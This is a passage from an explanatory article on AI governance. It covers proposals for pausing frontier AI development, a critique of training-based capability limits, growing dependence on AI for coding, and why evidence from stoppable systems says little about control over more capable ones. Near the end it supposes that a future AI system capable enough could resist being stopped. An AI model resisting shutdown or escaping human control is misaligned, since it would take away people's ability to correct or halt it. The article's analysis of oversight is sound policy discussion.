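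Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, according to The Decoder. An industry-wide pause requires rivals to agree on what to limit and to check that everyone complies. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their systems. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own figures, but also pointed out drawbacks in the measure. It leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as coding and solving science problems, so a company could stay below the limit and still build a much more capable system.

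Postponing the next model is also easier than giving up the present one. Claude writes nine tenths of Anthropic's code. If the company stopped using it, it would need another way to get that code written, and its engineers have had less and less practice at writing code themselves.

### Evidence from systems people can still stop

All of these systems are weak enough for people to switch off, and companies try to release only those they think they can control. Observations of such systems can fit opposite predictions about much more capable ones. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely. The first is that people will always be able to take decisions back from AI systems, and the second is that they will lose this ability once the systems become far more capable. The chance of seeing roughly what has happened so far might be 90 percent if the first view is right and 80 percent if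 the second is, because on the second view serious trouble comes later. The evidence then raises the probability of the first view only from 50 to 53 percent.

More data of the same kind won't help much, and the existing data are patchy. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that almost all information about the automation of AI research comes from what companies choose to release. It warns that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

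It would be more useful to test whether people can take work back from AI systems. Anthropic could have some of its teams work without Claude for a month, and Utah could suspend the prescribing system for a week to see how patients and clinics manage. Hospitals test their backup generators for the same reason. These drills would show how dependent people had become while they could still reduce that dependence. However, a successful drill with today's systems wouldn't show that people could stop a system capable enough to resist.
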